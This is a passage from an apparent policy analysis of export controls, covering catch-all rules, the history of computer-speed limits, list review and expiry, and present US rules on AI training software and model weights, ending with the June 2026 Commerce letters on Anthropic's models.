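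A stricter technology control could have made it a clearer offence for Khan to take drawings abroad, though it could not have stopped him from using what he remembered. But Dutch prosecutors had already convicted him without one, and the conviction was overturned because of a problem with the summons.

### What the remedies can do

Catch-all controls spread quickly in the 1990s. The United States already had one for nuclear uses, and in December 1990 it extended the idea to chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The EU and Australia followed in 1995, Japan in 1996 and Argentina in 1997. By 1998 about two-thirds of NSG and missile-regime members had some form of catch-all, according to the US Commerce Department's Office of Nuclear and Missile Technology Controls.

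A catch-all control would have added nothing in Leningrad or in the Matrix Churchill case, because the machines already needed licences. One might have helped in Malaysia, but SCOPE said it did not know the destination, and a control that depends on the seller's knowledge gives the seller a reason not to ask. A government can make it harder to claim ignorance by publishing the names of buyers of concern, as the United States began to do with its Entity List in 1997.

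Sharing denials helps only when a government has denied a sale. Japan, Norway and Britain approved the sales, so there were no denials to share. Notices of approvals would have been more useful in the Cyril Bath case, if France had sent them. Within the EU, sharing denials could reduce exporters' shopping around for a lenient authority, though the auditors found that member states were not making full use of the existing information systems.

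Visits to buyers would have had the best chance of exposing the Leningrad sale. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the first four machines, so the suppliers' side knew where the machines went. The companies had strong reasons to keep quiet, so the visitor has to be independent of the seller. Moscow would very likely have refused to admit a foreign official to a naval shipyard, but a licensing office could have rejected the application because of that refusal. Visits are less conclusive for a general-purpose lathe, which can make pump parts on the day of the inspection and shell fuses the next week. Visits also take staff, so a government could realistically visit only the buyers of its most important machines.

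Some toolmakers fit a sensor that disables a machine if anyone moves it, until the maker's staff unlock it. This targets resale without requiring the maker to guess which buyer will sell the machine on. A sensor would not have affected the propeller machines, which went straight to the forbidden site, and older machines such as the 2001 model may have no such device. There is little public evidence on how well the locks withstand a skilled owner. They also burden harmless buyers, who need the maker's permission to rearrange their own factories and may lose the use of a machine if the maker closes.

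### What carries over to software

Several of these discoveries depended on physical evidence that software transfers don't leave. Investigators could find centrifuge parts on a ship, and analysts could follow lathes through customs records. A program sent over the internet involves no cargo and creates no customs record, and because the sender keeps the original, nothing goes missing.

On paper, a catch-all applies to software as easily as to a lathe, but it works only where the supplier knows the customer. A company that sells a program under contract can check names against a published list, but an author who posts code for anyone to download cannot, and published software is largely outside the controls anyway. Shared denials also depend on the supplier knowing the customer, and they are weaker for software than for machines because a buyer who is refused a program needs only one copy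 from anyone who has it, while a buyer who is refused a machine has to find another.

Software controls have no real equivalent to a factory inspection, in which an inspector can count the machines and return a year later to count them again. Audits of a supplier's records may reveal an unauthorised transfer, but they cannot establish that a customer made no copies.

The lock has the closest software counterpart, a program that runs only with a key tied to a particular computer. The key gives compiled software some protection but source code almost none, because a programmer can find the check for the key and delete it. Suppliers get much firmer control by letting customers use the program only remotely, since customers then have no copy to pass on. But many harmless customers would object to sending the supplier their data, and they would lose access if the service failed.

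A supplier can also withhold support after delivery. The Soviet buyers had contracted for years of service along with the propeller machines, and Norway ended all software and hardware support when the sales were discovered. Toshiba Machine was convicted partly for what it supplied after delivering the machines. A government has similar leverage over users of a program that depends on frequent updates, until they can maintain it themselves.

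Governments have long worried about the knowledge that people carry. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) held their first working group meeting on intangible transfers in 1998. They compared national rules on internet transactions, foreign students in nuclear programmes and scientists attending conferences. They noted that members balanced academic freedom against control differently, and agreed to continue the discussion the following year.

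People with inside knowledge can reveal violations even when there is nothing to intercept. A disgruntled manager may have exposed the Toshiba sale, and internal papers exposed Priminer's sale. A government that controls software therefore has more reason than most to protect employees who report violations. Britain set a discouraging example with Paul Henderson, a director of Matrix Churchill who had given British intelligence blueprints and information about the rocket project. Customs prosecuted him anyway, arguing that informing gave him no immunity and that he had never disclosed his own company's part in the contracts.

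## Keeping the list short: review, removal and expiry

A new entry on a control list usually has a sponsor, such as an agency that has just caught a smuggler, but a removal rarely does. An official who deletes an entry can expect blame if the item later turns up in a weapon, and little credit from companies that no longer need a licence. Even so, governments have shortened their lists and loosened old limits several times, though often late and under pressure from industry.

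### CoCom's core list

In June 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, CoCom's members agreed to delete 30 items from their industrial list, which covered civilian goods with military uses. They would replace the rest with a "core list" of strategically essential items, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Britain had proposed the idea, and the United States had a similar plan. Marlin Fitzwater, the White House press secretary, said the new list would be "built from scratch", guided by the Defense Department's military priorities. This approach reverses the usual burden of proof, because someone has to justify every item that stays on the list.

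The members agreed on the core list in May 1991. Fitzwater (1991) announced that it halved the existing controls, after a 33 per cent cut the year before. Together, the two cuts would have left about a third of the original total. Most of the computers American companies exported no longer needed a licence. Hansard's *COCOM Talks* (1991) described the same change as a reduction from 80 items to ten categories, but these counts are not directly comparable because one category can hold many items.

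Fitzwater said the list was overhauled because the strategic situation had changed and because some technologies had spread so widely that the old list was obsolete. The spread of technology alone might not have been enough. Tech Monitor reported that talks in February 1990 had stalled, largely because of American resistance. Few lists lose their main target as CoCom's did, so a drafter can copy CoCom's method but can't rely on a similar occasion to use it.

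### Raising the limit on computer speed

The United States had to keep changing its controls on fast computers because the machines kept improving. From 1991, officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) with figures from the rules.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
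|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users | Licences for Russia, China and similar destinations |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users | The same destinations |
| 2000 | 28,000 | The same destinations, all users |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
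| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. Looser policy explains some of the rise, but without the increases the controls would soon have covered office equipment. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1996 limit for a civilian buyer in Moscow.

Officials increasingly based the performance limit on the computer market. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that speed were widely available. The 2002 limit reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, since a popular server with 32 of them would run at about 190,000 MTOPS. Such a limit spares ordinary customers, but officials can't tell from it what a weapons designer could do with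 a machine just below it.

The measure also went out of date. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that people had linked uncontrolled computers to reach 70,000 MTOPS while the limit was 28,000. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was no longer valid. In 2006 the United States replaced it with weighted teraflops, which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the previous December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

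### How long a limit lasts

If a drafter sets a limit at ten times the performance of an ordinary machine, ordinary machines will reach it after about 3.3 doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is roughly 10. That takes about 5 years if performance doubles every 18 months, or 6.6 years if it doubles every 24 months. In general, a limit lasts for the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the margin, which here is a factor of ten.

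| Limit compared with an ordinary machine | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 10 years | 13.3 years |

Raising a limit's margin from ten times to a hundred therefore only doubles how long the limit lasts, and in the early years it exempts machines that are far more powerful.

The top row matches a real change made in December 2021, when Wassenaar members agreed to raise the computer limit 2.4 times, from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that large database servers had come close to the old limit and that members expected the new one to allow for a few years' growth. The American change took effect in March 2023, fifteen months after the agreement. If server performance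 doubles every two years, about half the margin was gone before American exporters could use it.

Controls on knowledge can lag further behind. When the hardware limit was 190,000 MTOPS, the basic Wassenaar limit for computer software and technology was still 28,000, according to the Federal Register. A company could freely ship a computer that fell between the two limits but would still need permission to explain how to build it. Drafters of upstream controls can avoid this by tying the limits together, so that raising the limit on a product also raises the limits on the tools and know-how for making it.

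### The Stanford study: is there anything left to control?

In 1995 the US Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study on where to set the computer limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) started from three premises: some important security problems require fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on such problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. If any of the three is false, the control is unjustified or cannot work.

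From these premises the researchers derived two bounds. The lower bound was the speed below which governments could no longer keep track of machines, given their size, price, ease of upgrading, number sold and sales channels. The upper bound was the speed needed by the least demanding important military application that uncontrollable computers could not handle. A limit made sense only between the two, so if the lower bound rose above the upper one, there would be nothing useful left to control.

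In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for a control limit, below which computers could not be effectively controlled, at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One group of military research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit could therefore still be set below both groups. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so uncontrollable computers would overtake the first group within about two years and the second by the end of the decade. They recommended a review at least once a year and observed that the government tended to put reviews off until industry pressure became intense.

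GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found serious weaknesses in the study. The researchers had not measured what it would cost to track computers. They suggested that tracking became difficult between 200 units and several thousand, which is too wide a range to set a limit. They had also examined only American military uses, because the government did not systematically collect data on how other countries used such machines. The auditors added that Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, since Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

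That last finding conflicts with the study less than it seems to, because GAO asked whether foreign companies would sell the machines, while Goodman and colleagues asked whether anyone could keep track of American ones after the first sale. A computer may have no foreign competitor and still be impossible to trace through resellers. The study's evidence was thin, as GAO showed, but its method was sound. Its forecast was, if anything, too low, since by 2000 officials considered machines of 28,000 MTOPS widely available.

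The government followed the study only in part. Its 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users matched the study's analysis, but its limit of 2,000 for military users was well below the speed the study found controllable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the lower limit.

### Did the removals come too early?

CoCom's first round of deletions is the clearest warning about removing items from a control list. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* says that almost all of the thirty categories freed on 1 July 1990 could help make nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. They included skull furnaces, the type Iraq had ordered in a shipment that the White House stopped only after the seller had crated it. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* warned that the core list would probably also free filament-winding machines, which can make centrifuge parts.

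CoCom had aimed its list at communist states, not Iraq, so its members could reasonably shorten it as the Soviet threat shrank. But some entries had also been restricting nuclear programmes elsewhere, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet have a dual-use list to which they could be moved. The 1991 agreement allowed each country to keep controlling goods that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It would be safer to check what else an entry restricts and move it to a suitable list before deleting it.

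The 1996 computer rules also had an early failure. Exporters sent computers to Russia and China without licences, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Those 17 sales were illegal even under the higher limits. The problem was that the limit now depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military, and exporters had to decide which, sometimes without information that only the government had. Computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, which saved much paperwork but also meant that officials checked far fewer buyers.

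GAO also found that the administration had not assessed the threat before loosening the controls. An Energy Department study, finished two and a half years later, concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. A country building its first simple weapons could manage with personal computers. Freeing the faster machines therefore did harm security, but keeping the old limit would have delayed China only until such speeds became ordinary.

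Congress reacted by making the controls harder to remove. A law for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia and China, and required officials to check each one after delivery. Raising the notice level took six months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that about 700 checks were outstanding by January 2002, some of them on computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence. President Clinton had said a year earlier that he favoured ending the controls, but the law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

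### Exemptions, foreign suppliers and consensus

Governments can also decontrol goods because they sell in large numbers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department decontrolled the first wave of personal computers, including the IBM PC-XT. Millions were in use and factories in many countries made them, so Goodman and colleagues considered it impossible in practice to keep them from hostile states. The 2023 chip rules similarly exempt chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres but, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, only if their total processing performance is below 4,800. A mass-market exemption with a fixed threshold needs the same regular review as the control, because a future games chip may exceed that threshold.

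Foreign-availability reviews are slower. Officials investigate an exporter's claim that buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) found that the Commerce Department took 16 months on average to finish a case, rather than the 90 days envisaged in the 1979 law. Unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months. The department had trouble obtaining evidence and was reluctant to publish a finding unless the Defense Department agreed. At the 18-month doubling rate, a new model could perform nearly twice as well as the one under review by the time an average case ended.

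Such evidence does sometimes lead to a removal. In 2023 BIS took fluorinated silicone fluids off its list because market research submitted to Wassenaar showed that countries outside the group had learned over two decades to make them.

The common lists of Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group change only by consensus, which limits scope creep because one sceptical government can block a poorly justified addition. One government can also block a removal, as the United States found in 2016 when it tried to narrow the controls on hacking tools. Bargaining between two governments can also limit how far controls are relaxed. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500. Consensus does not stop a government from imposing controls of its own. In 1979 GAO counted 38 categories of industrial goods that only the United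 States controlled.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Defense Department's Militarily Critical Technologies List, which grew out of the Bucy report, was meant to focus controls on the exports that mattered, but it became too large to use for that purpose. In the 1980s agencies also used it as a guide when they restricted what unclassified research scientists could publish or present.

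By 2006 the Defense Department had added a second list, for technologies still in development. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) states in its full title that the lists "rarely inform" export control decisions. Officials at the Defense and Commerce Departments had found them "too broad, difficult to use, and out of date", according to FreightWaves' *GAO*. The Defense Department was supposed to update the lists every four years, but it relied on industry volunteers and rarely met that schedule.

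When GAO looked again in 2013, updates had stopped altogether. The department had taken the public version off the internet and marked the restricted version as being for information only. Export control officials were not using the list for its original purpose. GAO recommended that the department seek relief from its duty to produce a list if it no longer thought the list was the best solution.

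The list was so broad that it took a lot of work to maintain, and poor maintenance gave officials another reason to ignore it. A cap on its length might have helped, because anyone proposing a technology would have had to name one to drop. CoCom's core list had no cap either, but governments had to license exports of the items on it, so they and their exporters had a reason to argue about each entry.

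### Reviews with a consequence

A duty to review is weak if nothing happens when officials neglect it. In 1977 Congress ordered a 1978 review of the goods that only the United States controlled. GAO found that the agencies had not completed it, and the controls stayed in force. Under principles printed in a National Academies appendix, governments should periodically "re-justify" restrictions, but an agency can do that by copying a paragraph from its previous review.

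A control with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. The doubling calculation is a rough guide to when that date should be. If a limit is set at ten times ordinary performance, a three-year term would leave time to act before ordinary machines caught up, but if it is set at 2.4 times, even two years may be too long. To keep officials from renewing by habit, renewal should require a comparison with machines then on sale and a statement of what a forbidden user still could not do without the item.

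Expiry suits some controls better than others. A government could let a limit on computer speed lapse and restore it a month later with little harm, but a month without controls on centrifuge rotors could allow an irreversible sale. For items like rotors, the drafter might keep the control in force past its renewal deadline and require a public explanation for each late renewal.

A limit can also adjust automatically. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) suggested indexing the supercomputer limit because fixed limits had become obsolete. Indexing works when the aim is to preserve a lead over a rival, since the lead moves as the technology does, but it works badly when the aim is to prevent a particular result. The computing needed to design a given weapon does not grow when office computers get faster. The United States has tried both a holding category whose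 controls expire after one year and a self-adjusting limit on AI models.

### Signs of creep that an outsider can measure

Entries are easy to count, but the total is hard to interpret, as CoCom's ten categories show. Additions to a list of named parties are easier to compare from year to year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS added 185 parties to its Entity List in 2013 and 465 in 2023.

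The volume of licence applications measures how much trade a control affects, and can also show whether removing a control made any difference. After BIS eased defence-related licensing for Australia and the United Kingdom in 2024, applications for the two countries fell by about half in early 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025).

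| Year | Applications BIS handled | Share approved | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10,767 | 81% | – |
| 2013 | 24,782 | – | – |
| 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 38 |
| 2025 | about 30,500 | – | 62 |

As with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's licences, a high approval share suggests that many of the sales are harmless. In fiscal year 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security refused only 206 applications, about 2 per cent, though it returned another 1,826 without a decision. But the approval share leaves out companies that never apply, and it doesn't show any conditions that officials add to a licence. The share of applications that officials examine closely would be more telling. GAO's *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security* (1982) found that it was fewer than one in 17. GAO's *Licensing Data for Exports to Non-Communist Countries* (1984)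 estimated that dropping certain requirements would cut applications by 26 to 38 per cent.

Longer waits for a decision are the sign of scope creep that exporters notice most, but waits can lengthen for other reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took longer in 2025 than in 2023 even though it handled about a fifth fewer applications, so a growing workload is an unlikely explanation. Its *Annual Report to Congress* notes that the 2025 figure of 62 days is within the legal limit of 90 and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes the delay to the loss of roughly a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff. Averages also hide longer waits for some exporters. Members of a semiconductor trade group waited 76 days on average in the first half of 2025 for licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada and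 Japan, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Workload does matter over the longer run. Applications rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023, while the BIS division that reviews them had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The annual number of applications per post therefore rose from about 114 to about 174.

The age of a limit may be the best of these signs, because anyone with old copies of the list can check it and officials cannot improve it by working faster. In 2023 BIS removed an entry, unchanged since 1996, that covered technical data for four manufacturing processes. By then companies were using the processes to make golf clubs and cars. A limit's age is a good reason to ask for a review, though an old limit isn't always wrong.

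Compliance cost is the hardest to establish. A National Academies committee estimated in 1987 that controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion a year. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* repeats that figure and reports that some 40 per cent of American industrial exports needed a licence. The Defense Department estimated that the same controls avoided a similar amount of military spending, so the two estimates did not show whether the whole system was worthwhile. A cost for each entry would be more useful. An agency could ask a sample of exporters how many hours they spent on one entry, including the hours spent finding out that a product was not on the list, and publish the answer next to the number of sales the entry had stopped.

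## How present rules treat AI training software

The United States has written a temporary control specifically for software that trains AI models. It covered programs that learn to find objects in satellite pictures, and it appears to have lapsed in January 2023. A broader rule two years later covered model weights but not training code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the control on weights and removed it in November 2026. Training software is now subject mainly to general legal tests, catch-all controls and the government's power to impose a licence requirement by letter.

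### An entry for satellite-image software

On 6 January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export one kind of training program to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gave it the entry number 0D521. The entry covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used on images, to analyse geospatial pictures and point clouds, which are sets of measured points in space. A program was covered only if it did all four of these things:

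1. It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects in the images, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what the network should find and what it should ignore.
2. It evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples of what to find.
3. It trained the network on both sets of examples.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in other images, by matching the object's rotational pattern with the pattern in the examples.

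The entry covered only software that met all four conditions, so it left out almost all training software. A general machine-learning library, for example, failed the first condition because it has no interface for marking lorries on a satellite photograph. BIS also kept the exclusion for published software, so anyone could post a program that met all four conditions for the public to download.

The same precision made the entry easy to avoid. A company could sell the training program without the marking interface and let customers mark their images in a separate program. BIS said that items in this category may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control, but it didn't say which applied here or describe a misuse. The software could find missile launchers, but it could also count damaged houses after a flood. Without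 a fuller explanation from BIS, outsiders had little basis for judging whether the entry covered too much.

### Three years in a holding category

The entry belonged to a holding category called 0Y521, which BIS created in 2012 for items that seem to need control but fit no existing entry. A classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed a common control to the relevant supplier group. For any further extension, the under secretary in charge of BIS must publish a finding that it serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS does nothing, the item drops off the list and becomes EAR99.

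The government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned. But the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS used both extensions, as it explained in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), and the second ran until 6 January 2023.

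A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) table still listed that date in November 2025, with no renewal. The table is for items that appear nowhere else on the control list, so BIS had apparently not moved the software to a permanent entry either. The control therefore seems to have lapsed, although its text remains in print. The table also includes an epoxy with a 2016 expiry date, so exporters cannot assume that a printed entry is still in force.

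The expiry clause worked as its drafters intended. Keeping the control required an official to make a public finding, and nobody did. The control's expiry does not show whether it was a mistake, because the pandemic had kept other governments from considering it properly. A committee's inability to meet would not have ended any advantage the software gave the United States.

### Why BIS chose weights over code

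In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from regulating a narrow use of AI to regulating the most powerful general models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more mathematical operations.

BIS made this choice after reviewing how developers build a model. They first design its architecture (the arrangement of its mathematical operations) and write it as code. At that stage the model's output is meaningless. They then train the model by feeding it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights until the output becomes useful. A foreign government with the code but not the weights could not use the model, and to produce its own weights it would need thousands of advanced chips, which BIS already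 controlled.

Code was a less promising target for controls. BIS noted that developers often publish basic architectures and supporting code, and that reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. A control on code would have burdened many programmers and kept little from a government that already had enough chips.

BIS kept to this choice when it structured the list. It put the weights in group E, for technology, but added no entry in group D for the software that produces them, even though the standard layout of a control list creates pressure to fill every group in a category. The existing software entry for AI computers covers programs specially designed for developing or producing the computers, but not programs that only run on them. The matching technology entry leaves out know-how for using those computers.

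BIS was right that most training code is a poor thing to control, but its reasons are weaker for the small part that leading laboratories keep secret. In the same rule, BIS attributed the lead of closed models over open ones partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances" that get more capability from the same computing power. If a private method halves the computing needed for a given result, a rival who obtains it gains as much as if it had doubled its supply of chips. Chip controls make such a method more valuable, because the rival cannot easily buy the extra chips.

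### How the limit on weights worked

BIS counted operations because it considered computing power a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, though it was open to better measures. In the entry's example of a simple network, a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations per piece of training data to produce an output and 4*N* to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with a trillion weights would pass the limit after about 17 trillion pieces of data, since 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> is 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

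Several provisions kept the entry from spreading to ordinary models. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. To give exporters certainty, BIS specified in the entry that this number should not fall when training methods improve, so exempt models would stay exempt.

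People who adapted published models also had an allowance, which the entry set at the higher of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> additional operations and 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best published model. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the entry is the legal text, and its figure is exactly a quarter of the basic limit.

| Operations needed to match the best published model | Closed models covered from | Extra training allowed on a published model |
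|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |

This design deals with the main weakness of fixed limits on computer speed, which officials had to keep raising as the market caught up. But someone still had to estimate the figure in the first column, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" that the entry did not name. An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to decide.

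The exemption also compared models by training operations rather than ability, which favoured companies with efficient private methods. Suppose that matching the best model the public can download takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations with published methods. A laboratory whose private methods are three times as efficient trains a model with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The entry would have exempted that model, even though matching it with published methods would take 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its abilities would be well beyond those of any public model.

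Another provision widened the entry by counting operations beyond a model's own training. Developers often train a model partly on text that another model has written. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the operations spent generating that data also counted. If that model's weights were unpublished too, all the operations used to train it counted as well. A small model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could therefore reach the limit if it had learned from a closed model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. BIS had good reason to count this way, because a small model can pick up much of a larger one's ability. But a developer might not know how many operations a supplier had used to train the larger model.

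### What happened to the rule

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". Its text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on remote computing removed the entry on model weights.

The delay confused even specialists. In June 2026, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* described the rule as rescinded, while Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that the entry on weights was still in place but not enforced. Reddie's description was the accurate one at the time.

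The control on weights provides no evidence about how a moving limit works in practice, because no exporter had to apply for a licence under it and no dispute over which open model was best ever tested the limit.

### The general tests

Training software that has no entry of its own on a control list can still be controlled if it meets the "specially designed" or "required" test for a listed item. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann expects basic learning algorithms mostly to fail the "required" test. Suppose an arms company trains a model to recognise armoured vehicles for a controlled missile. The algorithm that adjusts the model's weights also trains translation programs and medical scanners, so it is not peculiarly responsible for anything the missile does. Thousands of labelled pictures from the missile's own sensor come much closer to meeting the test. Brockmann suggests looking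 for signs of the developers' purpose at each stage, because it becomes clearer as they select, label and reduce the data.

He thinks classification is often easier than it sounds, since many arms producers prepare or commission their own data. It is harder when a military customer buys a general model off the shelf. He also thinks that controlling every model that might end up in a weapon would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade. Governments differ in how strictly they apply "specially designed", so an exporter may get different answers in different countries.

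The tests depend on a link between software and a controlled item, and no list entry now covers a general-purpose AI model. A laboratory's secret code for training the most advanced models can therefore be extremely valuable without being "required" for anything on the list. The tests also leave out ordinary training code, because it is general.

Brockmann recommends that governments state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and publish how they interpret the two tests. He also suggests new entries for specific technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters. Entry 0D521 was a similar attempt at precision, and its history suggests that the parameters need to describe features a seller cannot easily leave out.

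### Helping someone else to train a model

On the day the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security explained how existing catch-all controls could apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), a licence may be needed to export advanced chips to a data-centre operator that will train models for such companies, or to transfer chips already abroad for that purpose. An American may also need a licence to provide "any contract, service, or employment" that may assist the training.

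The statement limits all this to cases where the person knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But its description of each activity mentions only knowledge that the training is for a company from one of those countries. A lawyer could read it either way, and the safer reading would lead clients to turn down civilian work. BIS added that exporters may not deliberately remain ignorant. It also warned that a foreign company could end up on the Entity List for such training even if nobody had broken the regulations.

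The provision on Americans' help matters most for software. It applies to what a person does, whether or not the code is on a list. An engineer who gets a free training library to run on a customer's chips may need a licence, even though anyone may download the library. The encryption rules of the 1990s drew a similar line between publishing a program and helping a foreigner build one, but they depended on the helper's intent, while the present provision depends on what the helper knows about the customer.

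The table shows how these rules apply to five transfers in December 2026, assuming that the code contains no controlled encryption, no other list entry describes it, and BIS has not written to the company.

| Transfer | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Posting a general training library for anyone to download | No, because published software is outside the regulations |
| Emailing a laboratory's private training code to its office in France | Ordinarily no |
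| Selling satellite-image training software to a farm-survey company in Brazil | Ordinarily no, though it was from 2020 until the entry lapsed |
| Sending private training code to a Chinese company known to train models for military intelligence | Yes |
| Helping that company, as an American, to run a free training library | Yes, on the natural reading of the 2025 statement |

### The June 2026 letters

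The assumption about letters matters because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict two AI models that had needed no licence the day before. Anthropic, an American AI company, had made its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models available to customers over the internet. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times.

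The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

Reddie recounts that officials had acted after hearing that an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had exposed were minor and already public. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter itself mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models,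 but the government did not publish its evidence.

BIS has long sent companies letters of this kind, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) observed that the breadth of this one was new. The article also reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The government has published neither the order nor its reasons, so such suspicions cannot be settled, even if they are wrong.

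On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order with a second letter, which let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It did not release Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, eighteen days after they began. His statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models.

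### Was using the model an export?

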